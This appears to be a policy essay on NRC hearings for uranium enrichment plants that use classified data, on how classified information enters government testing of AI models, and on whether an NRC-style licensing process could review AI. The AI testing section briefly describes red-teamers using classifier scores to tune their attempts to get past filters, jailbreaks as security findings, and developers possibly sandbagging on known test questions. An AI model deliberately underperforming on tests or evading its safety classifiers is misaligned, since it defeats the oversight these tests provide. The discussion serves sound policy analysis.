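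The loss of cross-examination probably matters more when the evidence is classified. An expert who has just read a classified calculation in a cleared room, and cannot take notes home, may notice its weak point only while listening to the engineer who wrote it. Under Subpart L, the expert's lawyer would have to pass the question to the judges and hope they follow up on the answer. If the evidence were unclassified, as in a dispute over flood maps, the expert could study it for weeks and put the same point in writing.

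Day 315 after the Orano notice is June 23, 2027, the month the NRC now expects to finish its review. Under the order, the Board should therefore hear the evidence while the staff is still examining the plant. An early hearing gives opponents a better chance to influence the design, but they would have to challenge the company's application without seeing the staff's safety report, which in earlier cases showed opponents where the staff had doubts. The Board can wait for the report if proceeding without it would harm the Board's consideration of an issue.

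The order also changes how a contested case ends. Once the Board has disposed of every contention, it must keep the record open and refer its ruling to the Commission, which cannot take final action until the staff finishes the environmental impact statement. The same applies if the Board rejects every contention as inadmissible, without hearing evidence. This provision soon mattered at Paducah.

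### What hearing the Paducah plant received

On May 5, 2026, the Kentucky Resources Council, a nonprofit environmental law group, asked for a hearing on GLE's license. Michael McVicker, a Paducah resident, filed his own request. The Council mainly argued that DOE may have lacked authority for its 2016 deal to supply GLE with depleted uranium. Together, the requests also called for a stricter earthquake study, an analysis of the combined effects of GLE's plant and General Matter's, and attention to contaminated groundwater that construction might disturb. None of these objections depended on how the lasers work.

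The Board rejected both requests on July 9. To take part, an opponent must have standing, meaning that the plant could harm them personally, and must raise at least one admissible contention. The Council based its claim to standing on a member, Mark Donham, who lives 17 miles from the site. According to WKMS's *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process* (2026), the judges noted that this was more than three times the greatest distance at which the Commission had presumed standing in an enrichment case. Donham had not explained how contaminants might reach his home. He also worked at a grocery store, about 10 miles from the site, that sometimes sold produce from West Paducah, but the judges found he had not explained how the produce might affect his health. The Board rejected McVicker's request because he had described where he lived only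 in general terms.

The Board also found every contention inadmissible. It ruled that the NRC could license the plant without deciding whether DOE could lawfully sell the uranium. The Council's director, Ashley Wilmes, replied that the supply of this uranium was a main reason for choosing the site. The plant would indeed have much less reason to be in Paducah without it. But the Board was deciding whether the law requires the NRC to examine the deal before issuing a license, and a weak business case is not by itself a safety problem.

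The rejection ended the contested case but left the mandatory hearing in place. The same three judges were in charge of it, and on July 13 they started preparing for the classified evidence. In the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Request to Commission* (2026), they asked for a classification adviser under § 2.904, partly to learn how to discuss the laser process "as openly and transparently as practicable" without revealing secrets. The request suggests that they wanted to avoid the Wilmington Board's approach of closing the whole hearing. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission appointed an adviser.

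On August 26, the Commission canceled the mandatory hearing. In the same order, it reopened the contested case that the Board had ended in July and declared that this case "constitutes the required on-the-record hearing". The Commission acted on its own initiative, to make GLE's case consistent with Orano's. The Council's appeal, filed on August 3, was still pending.

WKMS reported that the Commission rejected that appeal in October, when the staff issued the final environmental impact statement. In its report on the license, WKMS also said a "lawsuit" had been dismissed, which appears to refer to this same challenge before the NRC. There is no sign of a separate court case.

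The Paducah plant therefore seems to have received its license on November 30 without a hearing at which witnesses testified. The judges considered whether two opponents could take part and whether their objections were admissible. They apparently never reviewed the staff's safety report, which was unfinished when the Commission canceled the mandatory hearing. There is also no sign that they reviewed the classified parts of the application, which the staff would have given them as exhibits. The commissioners may have examined some of this material before the license was issued, but no published account of such a review has been found.

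The cancellation saved some time, though probably not much. Under the March order, the staff had a week to file its testimony and the Board had three months to decide, so an uncontested hearing would probably have added a little over three months. The wait after the staff's safety report had been about twice as long at the American Centrifuge Plant and Wilmington.

### Does section 193 allow it?

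Section 193(b) of the Atomic Energy Act requires "a single adjudicatory hearing on the record" for licensing an enrichment plant. The NRC must complete the hearing and issue a decision before it grants the license. There is a dispute over how much of the licensing decision the hearing has to cover.

Commissioner Matthew Marzano argued against the new approach in a statement attached to the NRC's Orano order. He said Congress wanted a comprehensive public hearing on whether to license the plant, and that the requirement becomes hollow if an early ruling that ends the case can satisfy the law. He cited a 1990 floor statement by Representative Miller, who described the provision as a "mandatory full adjudicatory public hearing". Marzano thought only Congress could abolish the hearing, though he did not object to abolishing it. He also warned that sudden changes of procedure could harm new enrichment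 projects more than a shorter schedule would help them.

The Commission gave little legal reasoning of its own. To show that Subpart L satisfies the requirement of a hearing on the record, it relied on *Citizens Awareness Network v. NRC* (2004), in which a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's simplified procedures. It addressed the timing of the environmental impact statement by keeping the record open until the statement was ready. The requirement of a "single" hearing also supports the Commission's position, because a contested hearing followed by a separate mandatory one looks like two hearings.

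Another argument for the Commission comes from its reform of reactor hearings. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), a law firm analysis, notes that the Act requires hearings for certain licenses without prescribing their format or purpose. But reactor hearings come under section 189, which does not specify that a hearing be adjudicatory or on the record, while section 193 requires both. This explains why Marzano could support the reactor reform and oppose the Orano order.

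These arguments justify some versions of the new procedure better than others. If an opponent wins admission and the Board hears evidence on a serious safety issue, that can plausibly count as the single hearing the law requires, even though much of the application goes unexamined. The Paducah case is much harder to defend. A ruling that Donham lives too far away decides who may attend a hearing and doesn't address whether the plant should have a license. The 2004 court decision doesn't support counting a refusal to hold a hearing as a hearing, because it concerned only how the NRC conducts them.

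Miller's statement is weaker evidence than the statute's text, because one member's speech does not show what the rest of Congress intended. But the text also ties the hearing to "the licensing of the construction and operation" of the plant. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the Commission would have to persuade a court that its reading is the best one.

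Under the new approach, an inadmissible objection could also deprive the public of a hearing it would otherwise have had. In its Orano order, the Commission promised an uncontested hearing if no contested one takes place. At Paducah, however, it counted a case as the contested hearing even though the Board had rejected both requests. If it does the same for Orano, a group that mainly wants independent judges to read the classified safety analysis might do better to stay out of the case.

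Marzano voted for the GLE order less than three weeks after opposing the one for Orano. According to the transcript of the NRC's *Affirmation Session* (2026), all five commissioners voted in favor and none commented. The official memorandum on the vote, *Staff Requirements* (Martin, 2026), lists further comments by commissioners as a non-public enclosure. Marzano may have thought that once he had lost the argument over Orano, both cases should follow the same rules, but his reasons are not public.

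A court may never settle the question. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that only a party to an NRC licensing case can ask a court to review the license. A group that the NRC refused to admit can challenge only the refusal, and normally has 60 days to do so. The Kentucky Resources Council could therefore ask a court to find that Donham had standing, but it would have a harder time arguing that GLE's license is invalid for lack of a hearing. GLE is the one party that clearly could sue, and it has no reason to. In October a representative said the Council had not decided whether to continue.

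## How secret information enters the testing of AI systems today

AI developers in the United States don't need a license to train or release a model, so no agency reviews their systems the way the NRC reviews an enrichment plant. But government testers examine some models before release, mostly by agreement with the developer. They look for dangers such as help with nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, and some of what they know and find is classified.

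### Three kinds of secret

A test can involve government knowledge, dangerous findings and trade secrets, and each has a different owner.

To test whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, a tester needs government knowledge to judge which answers are right. The scoring key may therefore be classified even if the questions are harmless.

Testing can produce dangerous findings. Testers may learn that a model can break into a certain kind of network, or find a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Whether such a finding is classified depends largely on who made it. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information as National Security Information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A company that finds a jailbreak on its own can normally publish it, but the National Security Agency (NSA) can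 classify the same jailbreak if the agency finds it. This limit does not apply to Restricted Data, so AI tests on nuclear topics are legally different from other tests.

A developer's most valuable trade secrets are usually its model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Officials don't need a security clearance to see trade secrets, but a federal criminal law forbids them to disclose the secrets without authorization.

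| Kind of secret | Example | Who controls it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government knowledge | Scoring key for questions on weapon design | The agency responsible for its classification | People who write and score the test |
| Dangerous finding | A working jailbreak | Whoever found it, unless it is Restricted Data | Engineers who have to fix the model |
| Trade secret | Model weights, design of the safeguards | The developer | Testers who run or probe the model |

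Giving testers secret information about an AI system can help them find other secrets, such as ways around its filters. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave American and British government testers direct access to the scores of its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous conversations. The testers could see how close each attempt came to setting off a filter and adjust the next one.

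### Tests of nuclear-weapon knowledge

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the DOE agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, has worked with Anthropic since 2024. BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse* (2025), a secondary account, reports that NNSA staff first tried to get dangerous answers from Claude in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) instead describes the purpose as finding ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments. The two tasks could overlap, but a model that cleared staff can use safely on a closed network may still be dangerous when the public can use it.

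The partners then built a classifier for conversations about nuclear subjects. NNSA drew up a list of warning signs, and the classifier was tested on more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's judgments. The classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary testing, and Anthropic deployed it on real Claude traffic.

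With this method, NNSA could share its judgment without handing over weapon designs. Anthropic's engineers had to build the warning signs into a commercial product, so the list was presumably suitable for people without clearances. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes the company as saying that these risks are hard for "a private company acting alone" to evaluate because nuclear information is sensitive.

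An accuracy of 96 percent means about a dozen errors in 300 prompts. The figure doesn't show how many were missed weapon questions and how many were false alarms, such as flagging a student's reactor homework. It also measures only the filter. The public has no comparable result from the earlier tests, so it can't tell whether Claude ever gave NNSA's testers something useful for a weapon.

NNSA staff who work with weapon designs need Q clearances. It is unconfirmed whether any Anthropic employee had one for this project, or how much of NNSA's assessment the company saw.

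### The testing center in the Commerce Department

Most other American testing goes through a small center in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

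In November 2024 the institute set up a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to gain access to specialists elsewhere in government. Its fields include nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. Its members include the Defense and Energy Departments and the NSA, and more than ten agencies were taking part as of May 2026, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses the center. PNNL (2024), an Energy Department laboratory in Washington State, said it was one of ten national laboratories in the group.

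The laboratories already employ cleared weapons experts, whom a small center would struggle to recruit. But neither NIST nor PNNL says how many TRAINS members hold clearances or which results go back to developers.

The center has also become less open. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three senior officials would make that move.

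Supporters of the change expect it to give the center more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Outsiders can't test either view without the reports. They also can't tell whether the missing reports contain classified material, because an agency can choose not to publish unclassified reports too. Even the center's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

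### A classified threshold for hacking ability

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives classified information its clearest legal role in AI testing. The order, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations. The process also sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross that threshold, after consulting other officials.

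Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. The order calls for protecting the developer's intellectual property and guarding against insider threats. The Congressional Research Service nonetheless warns that model details and cyber-threat data collected in federal systems could attract attackers.

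There are sound reasons to keep test questions secret. Merve Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that a public benchmark could let adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. A developer could also train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on known questions. But Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that engineers without clearances may never learn how their own model scored. The order leaves agencies to decide when sharing assessments is "appropriate", and it does not require an unclassified summary for Congress.

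The agencies met their August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), but the White House would not disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would use it. This secrecy goes further than the order, which requires only the benchmarking process to be classified. The rules for taking part could be published without revealing any test questions.

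The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed a partial remedy in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Under the group's outline in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers to assess the evaluation standards. These centers already employ experts with security clearances, so they could look for errors without making the benchmark public. But they also depend on government money, which limits their independence from the agencies they would be checking.

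### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, often before release, and publishes some of its results. British officials undergo their own national security vetting, but the number of institute testers who hold the higher levels of clearance is unconfirmed.

The institute depends on American consent as well as developers' cooperation. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. The administration reversed this policy in October. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, describes the earlier policy as a requirement for White House approval, while The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s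 testing of AI models* (2026) describes it as a request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was confident of access to the latest models but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The United States can share Restricted Data with Britain only under an agreement between the governments, so the institute's access to a model does not entitle it to American nuclear secrets. If NNSA gave a cleared Anthropic employee a classified scoring key, the company could not pass it to the institute on its own authority.

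### When a model's answer might be Restricted Data

Information can be Restricted Data no matter who produced it, as with the privately invented SILEX process. A model's correct description of an undisclosed weapon component, or its working design for a centrifuge rotor, could therefore be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on the screen.

A model can produce a correct figure by guessing, and a user without a clearance can't tell whether it is correct. A cleared official might disclose a secret by confirming the figure, even if it were already on the internet. The Department of Energy therefore tells cleared staff not to comment on whether such material is accurate, which makes it hard to tell a developer exactly which answer needs fixing.

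Models also combine facts from many public sources. DOE officials wrote their guides, including the rules on which combinations of facts are secret, for people preparing documents. The officials could not have reviewed every combination that a model might produce for millions of users.

Whether the weights themselves contain Restricted Data is a harder question. Suppose NNSA found that a model reliably gave a classified dimension in answer to a simple question. If that meant the weights contained Restricted Data, the developer might need cleared staff and approved computers for every copy, and could not lawfully offer the model to the public. If only the answer counted as Restricted Data, a filter that blocked it might be enough. There is no known court ruling or published DOE position on which view is right.

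The constitutional question came up in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), when a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the First Amendment allows such a ban.

Whether disclosing Restricted Data is a crime depends on the person's state of mind. Section 224 of the Act punishes people who disclose it intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that it will be used that way. A developer surprised by its model's answer would be difficult to convict, but one that kept the model online after a warning from NNSA would have a weaker defense.

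AI companies have a reason to leave tests of their models' nuclear knowledge to the government, because their own staff could create Restricted Data by accident without recognizing it or having the clearance to keep it.

### Who can stop a model

Developers do not need approval from any American agency to train or release an AI model. Officials had considered requiring government approval, but Trump specified in Executive Order 14409 that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could still block a model.

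On June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The order gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak.

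The government never published its order to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export license. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

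The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement on June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had added a new classifier. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, the order is harder to explain, but Anthropic is the only public source for CAISI's opinion. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, and some observers suspected that the government had singled it out. The government could have answered them with an unclassified statement of its reasons.

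The US government can also restrict a release by asking the developer to limit it. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best models for 18 days may not feel free to refuse such a request.

| Body or measure | Power before release | Power after release | Status in late 2026 |
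|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and other agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Testing if the developer agrees | None under the order | Framework finished but unpublished |
| CAISSI | Testing if the developer agrees | None | No longer publishes its research |
| Commerce Department's export controls | Can require a license for foreigners' access | The same | Used from June 12 to 30 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing if the developer agrees | None | Early access restored in October |
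| European Commission | No approval required | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Enforcement powers since August 2 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Would make testing compulsory | Daily fines | Proposed |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | Voluntary commitments | Signed September 29 |

None of these gives anyone a general power to refuse permission to train a model. Export controls come closest, because an order like the one in June could remove foreign engineers from a project.

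The European Commission has the broadest public powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must protect trade secrets it obtains this way, but it has no right to American classified information. If NNSA found a serious nuclear risk, the Commission's own experts might have to find it again. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a developer to withdraw a model yet.

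In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would come closest to a licensing system. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing program at DOE, including classified tests, and bar developers from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass the tests, so DOE would need another law to stop the release of a model it found dangerous. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill. In its July overview, the Congressional Research Service mentioned other proposals for mandatory testing, including the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act.

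The companies that signed the White House accord of September 29 committed to safety principles that Trump called "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The accord is voluntary, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force has 120 days, until February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. It has already told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), and Clayton has said it is considering a mandatory system. An intelligence chief can easily obtain classified test results, but there is no sign that the task force can block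 a release.

Illinois has turned to outside audits of AI developers, although the status and final terms of its law are unconfirmed. An auditor could read trade secrets under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would need a federal clearance to read findings from NNSA or the NSA, as well as an agency willing to share them, and a state can't provide either.

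## Which parts of the NRC procedure would work for AI review

Government testers already use classified material to examine AI models, but they have no procedure like the NRC's for combining it with public evidence in a decision that others can challenge. Several writers have proposed an NRC for AI, but most have reactors in mind, and no one seems to have published a comparison with the licensing of plants whose design is secret. The comparison below is therefore an inference from the enrichment cases, except where it names a source.

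### Arguments for and against an NRC for AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested such an agency, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) makes a fuller case, noting that companies already need licenses for high-risk work in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. It would require licenses only for the riskiest AI activities, and only where other rules seem inadequate. A license could cover just the wide release of a model or its development as well, since controlling release may not be enough if the model could cause large-scale harm.

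*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on the NRC's separate permits for building and operating a reactor. Under its version of licensing, a developer would have to present a safety case before development begins. A safety case is a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe to release. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* notes that the nuclear industry already has methods for checking the kinds of hardware, software and data that AI systems use.

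In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) favors a commission of about five members that could investigate, make rules and impose penalties, but he leaves open whether it should issue licenses. Some Democrats in Congress would go further with the Ban Superintelligence Act, which would create a federal department to license advanced AI development, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*.

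Critics think the nuclear comparison misleads policymakers. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that it distorts the debate about regulation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to the comparison because AI is a general-purpose technology. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Adam Thierer, a critic of technology regulation, fears that AI will suffer the fate of nuclear power, which he says was regulated "out of existence" through excessive caution.

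Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history. She concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The works on domestic safety rules were fairly optimistic. Some recommended that private auditors check a developer's governance and security while a public body takes part directly in the most safety-critical model tests.

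Thierer's objection applies only partly to enrichment. The owners of the Eagle Rock, Wilmington and full-scale Ohio plants already had their licenses when they gave up or scaled back their plans, so an NRC refusal did not stop them. Two to three years of review may still have made the projects less attractive.

### A safety case that depends on a classified test

Suppose Congress created an AI agency that followed the NRC's procedure, and required its approval before the release of the most capable models. A developer applies with a safety case, arguing that its model gives no meaningful help with nuclear weapons. The decisive evidence is a test conducted by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). A presidential memorandum gave NNSA the lead in testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort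 to Harness AI National Security Mission*.

In a hypothetical trial with invented numbers, NNSA recruits 60 engineers who have never worked on weapons. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model without its safety filters. Each engineer attempts one task, and weapons experts mark the answer right or wrong. The agency has defined "meaningful help" as an increase of more than ten percentage points in the success rate. Six of the 30 engineers without the model succeed, compared with seven of the 30 with it, an increase of 3.3 percentage points. The developer says its model has passed.

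| Part of the file | Who supplies it | Who reads the full version | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, limit and main argument | Developer | Anyone | Everything |
| Size of the groups, recruitment and marking method | NNSA | Anyone | Everything |
| Overall success rates | NNSA | Anyone | Everything |
| Tasks, scoring key and answers | NNSA | People with a Q clearance and a need to know | A list of broad subjects |
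| Success rates by subject | NNSA | People with a Q clearance and a need to know | Whether any subject raised concern |
| Model weights and design of the filters | Developer | The agency's technical staff | A general description |
| Review and decision | AI agency | Cleared reviewers, judges and parties | A report that marks and explains each cut |

### Deciding in advance what is secret

The officials in this example need a classification guide before they run the trial. If they wait until they know the result, they will have a reason to classify an embarrassing score. In the guide, they would specify, for instance, that overall success rates are public but a high score on one subject is secret because it would show a weapon builder where to use the model.

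In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson similarly call for the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises questions about nuclear secrets, and to tell developers how to test for them. They write that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but that smaller developers will need a clear process as their models improve.

DOE would have to write the guide's nuclear entries because it controls Restricted Data, and the AI agency would add entries on models and safeguards. Most of the developer's engineers could not read the classified guide, so they would need an unclassified version that lists the kinds of output to block and report.

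The enrichment cases show how a guide can fail. The SILEX technology guide was almost ten years old when the NRC licensed the Paducah plant, and the Commission's order for Orano's centrifuge plant refers to guides for a laser process. An AI guide would probably become outdated much faster. It might classify a kind of test result because only an exceptional model could achieve it, and a year later cheap models might all do so. Reviewing the guide on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, would help, as would a rule that the latest version always applies.

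### A cleared site for the model and the test

NNSA's tasks contain secrets, so its staff cannot type them into the developer's ordinary service. The developer does not want copies of its weights spread across government computers. A cleared site solves both problems by keeping the model and the tasks in one protected place.

This has a precedent. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. A government site was probably the quickest choice. To hold the test at its own offices, a developer would need a facility clearance and a review of any foreign investors, which took ten and a half months when GLE changed owners.

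A government site also has drawbacks. After the trial, its computers would hold Restricted Data as well as the developer's weights, and NNSA would have to protect or destroy both. Getting the computers approved could also take a long time, judging by GLE's repeated requests for interim authorization of its classified network.

Security at the test site would protect the test but not the finished model. Enrichment machines stay behind a barrier after the NRC licenses them, but an AI developer wants as many customers as possible. If the unfiltered model revealed secrets, security at the test site would not stop a user who got around the filters from learning them.

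### Permanent cleared reviewers

Someone outside NNSA has to decide whether the trial supports the developer's claim. Weapons experts can tell whether the tasks cover the important difficulties in building a weapon, but they may not notice if the engineers used the model badly, which would make it look safer than it is. The agency therefore also needs people who know how to get the best performance from a model.

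*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says a review body would ideally have expertise in AI and risk assessment, enough capacity for detailed work, powers to gather information, and access to the model. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) adds security vetting for key staff, because test results might reveal new methods of attack. If the review body cleared every employee, as the NRC does, reviewers could start work when an application arrives. An agency that waited for an application before requesting Q clearances could lose about eight months.

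The NRC's workload gives a rough idea of the staff and money an AI review would need. The NRC expects to spend 8,750 staff hours on Orano's plant. To do the same amount of work in the 30 days that developers may now give government testers, an AI agency would need about 50 people working full time on one model. At the rate in the NRC's 2020 estimate for Centrus, about $278 an hour, the review would cost around $2.4 million. The current testing center in the Commerce Department could pay for about four such reviews a year with its entire $10 million budget. An AI review may need far fewer hours because it would not have to cover earthquake safety, though reviewers would have to examine the model's many possible uses.

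Frequent applications would at least keep AI reviewers in practice. NRC staff can wait years between applications for enrichment plants and may retire in the meantime. But AI reviewers would find it harder to stay independent of NNSA, which in this example writes the test, marks it and helps decide which results are secret. If the reviewing agency borrowed its weapons experts from DOE laboratories, those experts would be checking their own colleagues' work.

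### What outsiders could check in the public version

The public part of this file is enough to show that the trial doesn't prove the developer's claim. With success rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n people each, the standard error of the difference is:

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With seven and six successes out of 30, the standard error of the difference is about 10.6 percentage points. The upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval is 3.3 + 1.645 × 10.6, or about 21 points, so the trial is compatible with an increase twice as large as the ten-point limit. If the success rates stayed the same, NNSA would need slightly more than 200 people in each group to rule out an increase above the limit.

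Any statistician could make this calculation without seeing the tasks. But the remedy would require more than 400 new Q clearances, which would cost almost $4 million at the NRC's price, unless the laboratories could find enough people who were already cleared but knew nothing about weapons.

Some published proposals support this kind of divided file. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker, but argues that they have no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model. Sunstein suggests that his commission might write its first report on AI risks in classified and unclassified versions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of reviewer and the amount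 of disclosure as separate questions, each with options from "minimalist" to "comprehensive".

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, shows what such a report could look like. For each item, it sets a minimum level of detail and a higher one for full credit. It warns against publishing detailed instructions for acquiring weapons or completing critical parts of an attack. If a company hires outside testers, the testers are supposed to fill in the parts they know best, such as how they built the test, and NNSA could do the same here.

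The developer could also publish a harmless version of the trial. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study biological and chemical risks often use tasks such as making medicines because the dangerous equivalents raise legal and security problems. A nuclear version might ask engineers to design radiation shielding for a hospital. Outsiders could repeat the harmless trial, and cleared reviewers could report whether the secret one gave similar results. The harmless trial could miss a danger, though, because a model that is no better than the internet at shielding might still be much better at the secret weapons problem.

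In the public versions of the NRC's safety reports on the Ohio plant, marked cuts left far more of the argument readable than summaries of whole appendices did. Even the report with the summaries gave the public more information than the current AI process does. Under the White House framework, neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

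### How an opponent could contest the claim

Suppose a group of university physicists objects to the application. They argue that 60 engineers were too few, that the engineers had too little practice with the model, and that the tasks left out a stage of weapons work where the model might be especially helpful.

Judges could hear the first two objections in public. The third depends on the secret tasks, so the group would need an expert with a Q clearance and a reason to see the relevant pages. The public list of subjects might provide that reason. Under the NRC's rules for classified evidence, NNSA would first have to offer an unclassified statement, perhaps that the tasks covered every stage where inexperienced people usually fail. If the expert had good reason to doubt this, the judges could hear the dispute in a closed session. They might then issue a public decision ordering a larger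 trial and explain their ruling on the missing stage in a classified annex.

It is less clear who would be allowed to object. At Paducah, the Licensing Board found that a man who lived 17 miles from the plant had not shown it could harm him. Nobody would qualify to object to a model by living near it, and almost everyone would qualify if being at risk from a nuclear weapon were enough. Congress would have to write a different rule, such as admitting a limited number of expert groups.

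Clearances are another obstacle, because an opponent who applied for one when the case began might not receive it until after the model was on sale. A permanent, cleared opponent would avoid the delay. *Safety cases for frontier AI* describes a similar idea, in which a third party gives the regulator a "risk case" that attacks the developer's safety case, to reduce confirmation bias. Since 2015, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually hears only from the government, has been able to appoint outside experts who are eligible for clearance.

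The opponent's independence would need protection, since someone who depends on the agency for appointments and access may become too cautious. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that more independent reviewers may have less time and less practical experience with frontier models.

A bill proposed by Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. Evaluators overseen by the Commerce Department would assess the risk, and only ordinary federal judges in Washington could halt the model, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Federal judges do not have to apply for clearances, which would save time. But an NRC Licensing Board usually includes scientists or engineers, while a federal judge would depend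 more on expert testimony.

The hearing has the weakest supporting record of any NRC method, because its rules on an opponent's access to classified evidence are largely untested in enrichment cases. An AI agency that adopted these rules would be among the first to test them fully.

### Checking the model after approval

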